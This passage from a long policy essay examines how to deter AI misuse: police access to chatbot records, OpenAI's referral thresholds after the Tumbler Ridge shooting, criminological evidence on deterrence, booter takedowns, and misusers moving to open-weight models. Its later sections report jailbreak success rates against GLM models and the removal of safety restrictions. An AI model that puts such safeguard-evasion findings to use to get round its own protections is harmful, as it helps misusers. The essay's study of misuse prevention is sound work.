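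US prosecutors cited ChatGPT records in October 2025 when they charged a man with starting the blaze that became the Palisades fire in Los Angeles. Months before the blaze, he had asked ChatGPT for an image of people fleeing a fire, and he later asked whether someone is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire. He pleaded not guilty. Neither request needed a jailbreak, and prosecutors used the records much as they might use a search history.

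Police normally need legal authority to get such records from the company. Under the rules OpenAI has applied since 1 January, they need a subpoena or similar document for account details and a search warrant or its equivalent for conversations (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI can disclose data without either if it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. It normally tells the user before disclosing data, unless the law forbids telling them or doing so would be dangerous.

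Police outside the US sometimes have to use a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one government asks another to obtain the evidence, and the logs may be deleted while they wait. Police can ask OpenAI to preserve data for 90 days, with a 90-day extension, but without such a request OpenAI may not keep the records. Microsoft told the Virginia court that it stored Azure OpenAI requests for up to 30 days, much as Anthropic does with Fable 5 data, so the logs may be gone before police first hear of a suspect.

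Governments rarely request user data from Anthropic. In the second half of 2025, the company received two requests for the content of conversations, covering eight accounts, and provided data for both. It received another 20 requests for details such as names and email addresses, and provided data for seven. It received no emergency requests. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the same six months, or about 180,000 for every account whose conversations a government requested.

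That ratio exaggerates the gap, because many bans have little to do with crime, Anthropic reports national-security requests separately, and police can also find chats on a suspect's own phone. Even so, very few bans can have led to a criminal investigation in which police asked Anthropic for the conversations.

### When companies tell the police

Companies can also contact the police without being asked. US law requires online providers to report any apparent child sexual abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, from November 2026, announced a new detection tool and support for investigators. Companies have had more discretion over whether to report threats of violence.

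OpenAI's use of that discretion came under scrutiny after 10 February 2026, when an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge and then herself. About 25 others were injured. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported later that month that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June without referring her to the police.

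OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had flagged the attacker's account, and human reviewers had considered whether to refer it. They banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that a referral then required. OpenAI discovered her second account only after her name became public, even though it had a system for spotting banned users who return.

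After the shooting, OpenAI told Canadian police what it knew. However, the British Columbia government says OpenAI staff did not mention the account when they met provincial officials the day after the attack, at a meeting arranged beforehand, according to Seek Your Sounds. OpenAI asked the province for a police contact the day after that meeting.

OpenAI had begun making its referral criteria more flexible several months before the letter. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will refer the case, and mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult ones. O’Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it found it today. She also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems.

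In April, OpenAI published its standard for notifying the police. Automated systems flag an account, trained staff read the conversation in context, and the most worrying cases get a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This wording covers a person threatening a school better than one spending a year on a biological weapon, whose plan may be credible long before the harm is imminent.

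OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that is roughly one referral per million users at most. OpenAI gave no baseline. To judge whether its threshold for referral is about right, outsiders would need to know how many cases it considered and rejected, and how many referrals led the police to a real threat. The Community Safety Report that OpenAI plans to publish in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*) would be an obvious place for those figures.

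Courts may limit the discretion that OpenAI had in June 2025. Victims and their families are suing the company in the US, and British Columbia joined them on 21 September. The province alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, also said OpenAI had refused to share the attacker's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

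On 7 December OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss the lawsuits, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). It argued that it does not have the kind of duty to warn that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. California's Supreme Court recognised such a duty in the *Tarasoff* case in 1976. A therapist knows the patient, while OpenAI may have only a chat log and an email address, but its staff had read enough of this user's chats to ban her.

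OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. This supports its claim that the safeguards were working. But OpenAI's systems may also have recorded many warning signs, depending on how many refusals concerned violence and when they happened.

If the plaintiffs win, companies will have a strong reason to report more people, including some who were never dangerous. OpenAI has defended a high threshold for reporting partly by arguing that a visit from the police can be distressing.

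The threat of prison probably could not have deterred someone prepared to die, and the ban did not stop her. A referral to the police might have stopped her, because they can question a person and sometimes remove their weapons. This argument for involving the police is separate from deterrence, and it is strong for the most dangerous misusers because police intervention works even on people who aren't afraid of punishment.

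### Defendants out of reach

A company has to identify people before it can sue them effectively. The members of Storm-2139 were fairly easy to identify. According to anonymous posts in a forum that Microsoft monitored, one member had leaked his own name on public coding sites. Even so, Microsoft didn't name anyone until seven months after it discovered the stolen keys. A professional intelligence service would probably make fewer mistakes and be harder to identify.

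US courts can claim power over people who have never visited the country. Microsoft argues that the Virginia court has jurisdiction partly because the group used a .org web address, and the organisation that manages these addresses is in Reston, Virginia. If the court agrees, it can order US companies to hand over the group's domains, but it can't bring a defendant from Iran to Virginia. When Microsoft named the four defendants, only the one in the UK lived somewhere with a working extradition agreement with the US. Iran and Vietnam had none, and the US had suspended its agreement with Hong Kong in 2020.

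Many foreign defendants don't turn up in court. Fancy Bear, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, did not appear when Microsoft sued it, and the court awarded Microsoft the group's domains by default the following year, according to SC Magazine's *Judge rules Fancy Bear APT must forfeit malicious domains to Microsoft*. Another Microsoft case, filed in 2019 against two unnamed defendants, also ended in a default judgment, according to the *Order* (2021) of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia. The judgment took over a year even though nobody had objected.

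Defendants who respond can delay a case further. SDNY Blog's *Judge Cote Grants Google Permanent Injunction Against Botnet Operators* describes how two men accused of running a network of hijacked computers got an early default set aside, then lost after failing to cooperate with the exchange of evidence. Google had obtained its first emergency order in December 2021, before the default, so a court can disrupt an operation long before it reaches a final judgment.

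An AI company may be able to do little more against state-backed groups than ban and expose them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes banned accounts that promoted a self-described expert community in Israel while hiding their operators' Russian origins. Publicity can undermine a campaign that depends on hiding who runs it. Baker concludes in *Challenges for AI Misuse Prevention* (2026) that when the law can't reach such people, the alternative is to deny them the tools.

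The small number of cases also makes legal action less of a threat to people the courts can reach. A single Reddit forum for sharing jailbreaks had more than 229,000 members before Reddit banned it, according to PiunikaWeb. Most members were probably not criminals, but those who were had little reason to expect a lawsuit.

Suppose a fraudster expects to make $100,000 with a jailbroken model and has a one-in-1,000 chance of prosecution. Leaving aside the effort involved and the fraudster's other options, the punishment would have to be as bad as losing $100 million to outweigh the gain. If the chance of prosecution were one in 20, the punishment would have to be as bad as losing $2 million, and for many people a few years in prison might well be that bad.

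## Whether certainty or severity of punishment deters misusers

In Becker's model, doubling the chance of a sanction deters a risk-neutral person as much as doubling the sanction, so an AI company could choose whichever was cheaper. Real offenders seem to care more about whether they will get caught than about how severely they will be punished. The evidence comes mostly from street crime, and some of it applies poorly to AI misuse.

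### What the finding covers

Nagin concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters more than the severity of the legal consequences. This is narrower than the common summary that certainty deters and severity doesn't, because nearly all the evidence for certainty concerns the chance that the police catch the offender. The research leaves open whether people would commit fewer crimes if courts convicted more defendants or had to send more of them to prison.

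The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) summarised Nagin's work for US policymakers in stronger terms. It called the chance of getting caught "vastly more" effective than the punishment, and said there was no evidence that a higher chance of conviction adds to deterrence. Researchers have hardly tested whether it does, but readers could easily conclude that convictions don't matter.

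Getting caught must still have unpleasant consequences to deter people. Nagin suggests that many of these consequences are informal. People who are arrested can lose their jobs or their families' respect, even if the sentence is light.

### Evidence from policing

It is hard to measure how much the police deter crime because crime also affects policing. A city with a crime wave may hire more officers, so a simple comparison can make it look as if police cause crime. Researchers therefore look for changes in policing that were not caused by the crime rate.

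In an extreme case in September 1944, German soldiers occupying Denmark arrested the country's entire police force. Street robbery rose sharply, but fraud was less affected. This difference matters because AI misuse is more like fraud than robbery, in that police on patrol would not see it happen.

Between March 2002 and July 2003, the US government raised its terrorism alert level four times, and police presence around the National Mall in Washington, D.C. reportedly increased by half each time. Klick and Tabarrok compared daily crime reports and found significantly less crime on the high-alert days.

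Experiments give cleaner evidence. In Minneapolis, 3% of addresses and intersections produced half of all calls to the police. Sherman and Weisburd randomly assigned some of these hot spots about twice as much patrolling as the others, and total crime calls there fell by 6% to 13%. A later review covered nine evaluations of similar policing, seven of which found significant reductions in crime.

Studies of whole cities have held up less well. In 1997, Steven Levitt estimated how police affect crime by using the faster police hiring in US cities during election years. Election dates don't depend on crime, so this method should be able to isolate the effect of police. His estimate implied that 10% more police per person would cut murders by 30%. McCrary (2019), in *Are Big Cities More Dangerous?*, looks back at a 2002 comment that undid this result. A programming error had given the most weight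 to crimes whose numbers vary most, such as murder, when Levitt had intended to give them the least. With the right weights, the estimated effect on violent crime fell by almost half and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Police may still reduce crime, but elections change hiring too little for this method to detect the effect.

City records of police numbers also contain errors, which make the effect of police look smaller than it is. Chalfin and McCrary corrected for this in data from 1960 to 2010 and estimated an elasticity of about −0.5, meaning that 10% more police goes with about 5% less crime, with each crime weighted by the harm it does. Some of that reduction may come from locking offenders up instead of deterring them.

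Chalfin and McCrary (2017) review the wider economic literature in *Criminal Deterrence* and call the evidence for deterrence mixed. They found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and to attractive legal work, but far less that it responds to the severity of sanctions. In the inequality for jailbreak misuse, legal work is part of V, the value of the best alternative. Trusted-access schemes raise V for security researchers.

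Nagin thinks police deter crime mostly by standing guard where it might happen, rather than by catching offenders afterward. Faster responses to emergency calls, for example, don't seem to produce more arrests, because most people call well after the offender has left.

The patrol studies can't fully separate the effect of likely punishment from the effect of likely failure, because a robber who acts in front of a police officer will probably fail as well as get caught. This weakens the case for bans a little. A chatbot's closest equivalent to a police patrol is a refusal or a visible warning. A ban two days later is more like a detective's investigation, and the evidence that investigations deter crime is much weaker.

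### Evidence from longer sentences

Nagin singles out five studies of imprisonment as convincing. Four test much harsher punishment, and the fifth tests a short jail stay.

| Threat | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years or more for a third serious felony in California | People with two "strikes", and people tried for a second strike but convicted of something that didn't count as one | About 20% fewer arrests among those with two strikes |
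| Longer federal sentences for felons who used guns in Richmond, Virginia | Adults and juveniles in Richmond, and similar cities | No apparent effect |
| Adult courts from the age of 18 in Florida | Offending just before and just after the 18th birthday | A tiny drop, far from statistically significant |
| Adult courts, in a national survey of young men | The same before and after the age of majority | They thought jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points likelier, but there was no convincing change in the crimes they reported |
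| Imminent jail for not paying a court fine | People who owed fines, assigned at random to different threats | A substantial increase in payment |

The California result shows that severity can deter. The 20% reduction is fairly large, but it required the threat of decades in prison, and Helland and Tabarrok, who ran the study, found that the cost of imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit. The fines experiment worked with a short jail term because people who didn't pay were almost certain to serve it.

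Nagin's explanation is that each extra year in prison deters less than the one before. One possible reason is that people discount the distant future. Suppose an offender gives each further year in prison only 80% of the weight of the previous one. A one-year sentence then counts as 1, a ten-year sentence as about 4.5 and a 20-year sentence as about 4.9. Doubling the sentence from ten years to 20 makes the threat only about 11% worse, while doubling the chance of getting caught makes it twice as bad.

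The same argument supports adding some severity where there is almost none. Someone who can replace a banned account for a dollar faces a penalty close to zero, and the first increases from that level probably do the most good. The research on long prison sentences suggests that a life sentence for misusing a model would deter few more people than a ten-year sentence, but it doesn't show that making bans harder to evade would be a waste of effort.

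### A dissent about the statistics

*Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects* presents the contrary view, that certainty and severity ought to matter equally and that the usual gap between their measured effects may come from how researchers set up their models. It quotes the economist Gordon Tullock, who asked why a criminal should care about the difference between a one-in-100 chance of a year in prison and a one-in-1,000 chance of ten years, since the expected prison time is the same. Beccaria and Bentham, the founders of deterrence theory, stressed certainty, but they wrote when European punishments were savage and haphazard.

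Many early studies measured the certainty of punishment as prison admissions divided by reported crimes, which could mislead. If one state recorded crimes more thoroughly than another, its reported crime rate would be higher and its measured certainty lower. Low certainty would then correlate with high crime even if punishment deterred nobody.

This is a serious problem for comparisons of crime rates across states, which Nagin also distrusts. It is a much smaller problem for an experiment that assigns patrols at random. Discounting also answers Tullock's question, at least for impatient people. With the weights above, the one-in-1,000 chance of ten years is less than half as bad as the one-in-100 chance of one year.

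### Does speed help?

Deterrence theorists have traditionally considered the speed of punishment as well as its certainty and severity. An AI company can act on a violation within seconds, which no court can do. But Nagin explains that the effect of speed is unclear even in theory, because people would always rather pay a fine later but may prefer to get other punishments over with.

The best-known test is Project HOPE, a probation programme that Judge Steven Alm started in Hawaii. As *Revisiting the effectiveness of HOPE/swift-certain-fair supervision programs* (2024) describes, the court responded to each violation with an immediate but short jail term. Hawken and Kleiman evaluated the programme favourably in 2009, and courts elsewhere adopted the idea.

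The US government then funded a trial of HOPE at four sites with just over 1,500 people, reported in *Outcome Findings From the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (Lattimore, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2016). HOPE combined close monitoring and frequent drug tests with swift, certain and fairly mild sanctions. Lattimore and colleagues concluded that it was unlikely to give better outcomes and lower costs than ordinary probation for broad groups of moderate- to high-risk people. At two sites, more of the HOPE group had their probation revoked. Supporters were not persuaded, and the Niskanen Center urged the government to keep funding such programmes in *The Need for More Funding for HOPE/SCF* (2021).

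The trial is evidence that quick, reliable and mild sanctions don't work on everybody. Some of its problems wouldn't arise at an AI company, which doesn't have to pay for drug tests or serve warrants. But the courts knew who their probationers were, whereas someone banned from a chatbot can come back under another name.

Closing accounts quickly also limits how much harmful help misusers get, even if the bans deter no one. A company that closes an account after the third harmful request gives away less than one that closes it after the 30th.

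### Risk as offenders see it

Tyler's review of perceived risk, published by the research company NSI (2024), finds that people's estimates of risk often, but not always, affect how much they break rules. The National Institute of Justice says that criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes, which is one reason harsher laws do little to deter them.

In surveys, people who think they would get caught report less offending. Deterrence may explain only part of this link, because people who keep offending without getting caught also learn that the risk is low. Suppose a new user believes that an attempted jailbreak has a 10% chance of detection, about as firmly as if they had seen one of ten attempts detected. After 40 attempts of their own without consequence, a reasonable estimate would be one in 50, or 2%. If the real chance is 2%, about 45% of people who make 40 attempts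 will avoid detection every time.

A company might frighten newcomers by exaggerating how much misuse it catches, but the effect would wear off soonest among the people who try most often. They can also easily tell others on forums for sharing jailbreaks.

Secret detection causes a similar problem. If a company logs an attempt and says nothing while it investigates, the user reasonably concludes that nobody noticed. Silence may be justified when the company suspects a weapons project, but not for ordinary attempts.

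Police have also tried telling likely offenders about the risk in person. In Boston's Operation Ceasefire, they called gang members to meetings and promised that the whole gang would face every available legal penalty for any serious violence, including prosecution for unrelated drug dealing. Other US cities copied the approach. According to Nagin, later estimates of its effects are much more modest than the very large ones in some early reports. An AI company could do something similar only with groups it had already identified.

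### Attacks for hire

The closest online evidence comes from booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month. Most customers have little technical skill, and police think many are minors. Some want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Like casual jailbreakers, they use a cheap service from home and never meet the people they harm.

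Two papers report how the number of attacks changed after the police or others intervened. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues) covers the first five events in this table, and *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) covers the last two.

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Hack Forums closed its section for booters, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
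| A UK court sentenced a man involved in the vDOS booter, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seized Webstresser, the largest booter, and arrested its alleged administrators, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| A US court sentenced a co-author of the Mirai attack software, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| The FBI seized 15 web domains and arrested three operators, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
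| Police seized 49 domains and arrested seven people, December 2022 | 20–40% | About 6 weeks at most |
| Police seized 13 more domains, May 2023 | No clear fall | None |

Collier and colleagues conclude that publicity about court cases has no consistent effect on attacks. They don't treat the 40% fall in attacks after the Mirai sentence as evidence that severity deters, because other events were disrupting the market at the same time and the effect varied a lot between countries. Other sentences had no visible effect, including the two-year sentence given to the operator of another booter in April 2017.

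Their method is also a reason for some caution. They looked for periods when attacks fell well below the trend, then matched them with events in the news. With so many arrests, seizures and sentences to choose from, some matches could be coincidences.

Vu and colleagues found a significant fall in attacks after the December 2022 seizures in all four of their separate data sources. The fall may have been smaller or larger than "20–40%". After allowing for trend and season, their regressions give estimates from 13% to 43%, and one of those estimates is compatible with anything from 3% to 62%. Attacks also tend to dip around Christmas. In two of the four sources, they also fell significantly at Christmas 2021, when there was no such operation, so the seizures may explain only part of the 2022 fall.

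Of the 48 booters that lost their domains in December 2022, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. Their web traffic was 80–90% lower than before, but the total number of attacks recovered, probably because customers found other services or methods. All 11 booters seized in May 2023 returned, after a median of 42 hours.

The weak result in May could partly reflect the smaller number of seizures, but nine of those 11 booters had already lost a domain in December and carried on. The first operation seems to have driven out the less committed operators, so those who remained were harder to deter. An AI company that repeatedly bans the same group should expect a similar decline in effect.

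Fear doesn't fully explain the fall in attacks, because customers can't buy attacks from a booter that has vanished. Collier and colleagues believe the largest effects came from making working booters harder to find. Closing the section on Hack Forums put nobody in prison, but its effect lasted longer than that of any sentence or seizure in the table.

People involved with booters became more afraid of the police over the years. In 2014, booter operators told researchers that they weren't worried about the police. Around 2018, people on Hack Forums mostly wrote about how unskilled British police were, but after the 2022 seizures some wrote that they feared arrest. One operator told customers that the business was now too risky to continue. Repeated police action can therefore change what people believe, but it did not keep the number of attacks down for long.

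### Warning messages

The cheapest measure, which cost a few thousand pounds, had one of the longest effects. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people in the UK who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal.

Collier and colleagues used the US as a comparison, since it has a similar booter culture but didn't get the adverts. They set attacks on both countries at 100 in June 2016 and measured how steeply the numbers were rising:

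| Slope of the trend in attacks | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| During 2017, before the adverts | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| While the adverts ran | −0.1 | 6.8 |

UK attacks stopped growing for about six months and began rising again soon after the adverts ended. If the UK trend had steepened as much as the US one, its slope would have been 4.7. Attacks did not fall much, so Collier and colleagues think the adverts kept new customers away without changing the habits of existing ones.

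This comparison covers only two countries during a single campaign, and something else happening in Britain at the same time could have affected the result. Police in other European countries later ran similar adverts, which Moneva and Leukfeldt tested in 2023 by comparing changes in countries with and without them. Vu and colleagues describe the short-term effects as mixed, so the British result may have been unusually good.

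The agency also set up fake booter sites, which displayed a warning to people who registered. The sites drew about 7,000 visits in the two months around the December 2022 seizures, but interest faded within about a week of its peak.

Collier and colleagues doubt that the adverts worked by making people recalculate their chances of arrest. Many customers thought that using a booter was more or less legal and did little harm, and the adverts told them otherwise. A similar warning that jailbreaking is illegal would often be false, because getting around a chatbot's refusal from one's own account usually breaks a contract but probably isn't a crime. A company could truthfully say that the attempt breaks its rules, that it keeps a record, and that it reports serious threats to the police, but it is hard to predict whether that would be enough.

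AI companies can time their warnings better than the police, who had to buy ads next to search results and hope the right people saw them. A chatbot can warn a person right after they make the request.

### What carries over to AI misuse

In Nagin's research, getting caught means that the police have identified the offender. An AI company that closes an anonymous account knows only an email address. The user's family and employer never hear about the ban, so it lacks the social consequences that give an arrest much of its deterrent effect. The evidence that certainty of punishment deters therefore supports raising the chance that a misuser is identified more than it supports banning more accounts.

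Casual rule-breakers are the group most like booter customers. They are numerous and mostly unskilled, and many have probably never thought about whether anyone is watching. A prompt, truthful warning should deter a fair number of them, especially newcomers, and threatening anything worse than losing the account has little justification. Most of what they do is harmless, so deterring them has little direct benefit, but it does leave investigators with fewer false leads.

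Novices planning serious harm are much harder to study. Police experiments measure common crimes, and bioterrorism is too rare for patrols to have a measurable effect on it. Aircraft hijacking is a somewhat better comparison because it is also rare and serious and takes planning. Collier and colleagues cite a study by Dugan, LaFree and Piquero of hijackings from 1931 to 2003, which found that metal detectors and tougher enforcement reduced hijackings but tighter screening of baggage and customers did not. Metal detectors make a hijacking more likely to fail and the hijacker more likely to be caught, and a good classifier with human review might do the same for a weapons project. Longer sentences would add little, because an attempt to make a biological weapon can already bring life imprisonment in the US.

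Criminals who are motivated by money should respond to certainty of punishment if they respond to anything, and the 23 booters that never came back suggest that some do. The others show how quickly an established business can recover. Drug markets on the dark web have been at least as resilient. A large police operation reduced the number of active dealers for about two months but had no lasting effect on trade, and in another study that Collier and colleagues cite, the markets' revenue rose after well-publicised sentences. Publicity from lawsuits against people who sell jailbroken access may therefore not be enough to deter their competitors.

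Disrupting payments may work better than threatening punishment. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, only 11% of vDOS customers who had been paying through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. This approach doesn't depend on fear of punishment or on police being able to act in the seller's country.

Almost none of this research applies to state-backed groups, which US courts can't reach. The booter data weakly suggest that people beyond the reach of law enforcement respond less to it. After the Webstresser arrests, attacks fell significantly in the US and several European countries but not in Russia. Collier and colleagues connect this difference with Russia's approach to extradition. However, they knew only the victims' locations and had to assume that attackers mostly lived in the same country.

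Commercial spyware vendors may be easier to influence than their government customers because they have staff with careers, and often investors and a registered address. The informal sanctions that Nagin describes could matter a good deal to them if a company published vendors' names along with the evidence. This is an inference from ordinary crime, and vendors whose customers value ruthlessness might not mind the publicity.

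### Testing what a ban does

None of these studies followed people after an AI company banned them, and Anthropic's ban counts don't show how the same users would have behaved without a ban.

A company could test its milder sanctions with an experiment. It could take users who had been flagged for minor violations, show a warning to a randomly chosen half, and count how many in each half were flagged again within a month. If 20% of the unwarned users were flagged again, the company would need about 6,000 users in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 18% among the warned users. That is a small number for a service that bans millions of accounts a year. The company could test temporary suspensions in the same way. It could not reasonably leave suspected bomb-makers alone to create a control group, so it would learn little about the most dangerous users from the experiment.

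The results would also be easy to misread, because a warned user who opened a second account or took the same request to another company's model would look the same as one who had given up.

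## Whether misusers move to open-weight models and less protected services

A person banned from Claude or ChatGPT can download an open-weight model the same day. They need no account that someone could close, and the developer never sees their requests. If the model refuses a request, they can remove its refusals or find a copy with the refusals already removed. Sceptics conclude that strict companies lose customers without reducing harm.

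A ban could make things worse, because a misuser on Claude leaves a record that investigators can read and police can request, while the same person running a model privately leaves the company nothing. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe worries about an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu) released in June 2026. Saxe expects that criminals with a private model that capable could manage teams of hacking agents through every stage of an attack.

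Models without safeguards are easy to find. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, had more than 6,500 without safeguards in July.

But the sceptics' argument works only if banned users switch to a replacement that is about as useful. A ban still prevents harm when they don't bother to switch, or when the open-weight model is weaker, harder to run or less reliable than the one they lost.

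### Displacement in ordinary crime

People make the same objection to locks and street lights, which supposedly just send burglars round the corner. Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. They looked for displacement and for its opposite, diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls in places or at times that the measure didn't cover. Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives their results:

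| What offenders might change | Times researchers checked | Crime moved | Benefits spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactics | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Crime moved in about a quarter of these checks, and the benefits of prevention spread beyond the original targets equally often. Guerette and Bowers could compare the amount of crime that moved with the amount prevented in only 13 studies, and on average less moved than was prevented. An earlier review by Eck found little or no displacement in 91% of 33 studies. The European Crime Prevention Network's *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022) likewise concludes that many offenders give up when denied an easy target.

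The even split in the bottom row depends heavily on the results for place, where benefits spread more often than crime moved. Switching to another AI model is more like changing tactics or targets, and for those, displacement was more common than diffusion. The percentages are fairly rough. Two reviewers recorded whether the evidence in each study was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises readers to use the results only as a general guide.

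Whether offenders move depends on their motivation, their skills and the other opportunities nearby. A casual shoplifter won't travel to a distant supermarket just because the local one has improved its security. When police cracked down on a street prostitution market in London, many of the women left the trade, which they had taken up mainly because it was easy money. Career criminals and people who offend for money are more likely to look for another way to offend.

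A casual rule-breaker who wants a gory scene probably won't set up a private model to get it, but a fraudster might. Distance is much less of a barrier online, because an open-weight model is as easy to reach as any other download. Researchers can also miss displacement when offenders move somewhere that produces no data, such as a privately run model. The one-in-four estimate of displacement is therefore probably too low for professional misusers.

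### How far behind open-weight models are

Closed models, which people can use only through a service the developer controls, are still ahead of open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's testing body, CAISI, found GLM-5.2 comparable to GPT-5.2 overall and to Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks.

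Three other sources give broadly similar figures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects a research group's estimates for several abilities. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by Lyptus Research, and *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests.

| Ability | Source | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
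| Overall, since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 |
| Overall, GLM-5.2 | CAISI | About 6 |
| Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | 4–7 |
| Cyber, GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | 6–7 |
| Offensive cyber | The Decoder | 5.7 |
| Visual and spatial reasoning | Epoch AI | About 7 |
| Mixed, on published tests | *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 |
| Mixed, on unpublished tests | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 |

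The longer lag on unpublished tests suggests that published ones overstate the abilities of open-weight models, perhaps because developers can tune a model for a test they have seen. Consistent with this, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed Claude Opus 4.8 by 12 percentage points on a public software engineering test and by 19 on one CAISI had kept private.

There is less evidence about biology. The nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. AISI warns against generalizing from its cyber results to other subjects.

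A lag of a few months can make a considerable difference. The average gap on Epoch AI's capability index is 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Lyptus measured hacking tasks by how long a human expert would need to complete them, and found that the length of task models can complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Since the open-weight lag is also 5.7 months, an open-weight model can handle tasks roughly half as long. A model a year behind could handle tasks about a quarter as long.

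Averages also hide sudden jumps. In July, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious result, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best US models, but it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

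A month later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that it scored 84.5% on a test of its ability to find flaws, slightly above the 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. On the Chrome test, it scored 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. Kimi K3 had scored 32%, though different people ran that test.

GLM-5.3 came even closer to an older Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview only about four months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights.

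Most of these comparisons overstate what a misuser gives up by switching. CAISI, for example, turned off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but a misuser has to get past those safeguards. Someone who can't jailbreak Claude Fable 5 gets more hacking help from GLM-5.3, even if Fable 5 is the better model. Open-weight models' lag matters only to people who could otherwise have jailbroken or misused the closed model. As companies harden their models, fewer people can do this, and more misusers have a reason to switch.

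### What the safeguards on open-weight models stop

The open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious cyber requests in CAISI's test, even when the testers used a public jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the US models did.

In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyber or biology tasks, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test. This doesn't necessarily contradict CAISI's results, because CAISI's 30 requests stated a malicious purpose. A model that refuses only such requests is easy to misuse, since a user can leave out the purpose.

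The newer models are no better protected. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the offensive work in the joint government test. In an Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple methods that failed against Claude. After they removed the model's safety restrictions, it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests, according to Stokel-Walker. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM's developer, but the government testers had found much the same weakness in GLM-5.2.

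### Which tasks still need the strong model

Brown and colleagues, whose test of split-up tasks appeared in the case for detection, measured misuse against what an attacker could do with a weak model that has no safeguards. For a set of harmful tasks T, they define misuse uplift as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

where r_attack is the share of tasks the attacker completes by jailbreaking or otherwise misusing the strong model, and r_weak is the share the weak model completes when asked directly. If the strong model completes 60% and the weak one 20%, the uplift is 40 percentage points. If the attacker can download a better model that completes 50%, the uplift falls to 10 points, although the strong model is just as dangerous as before.

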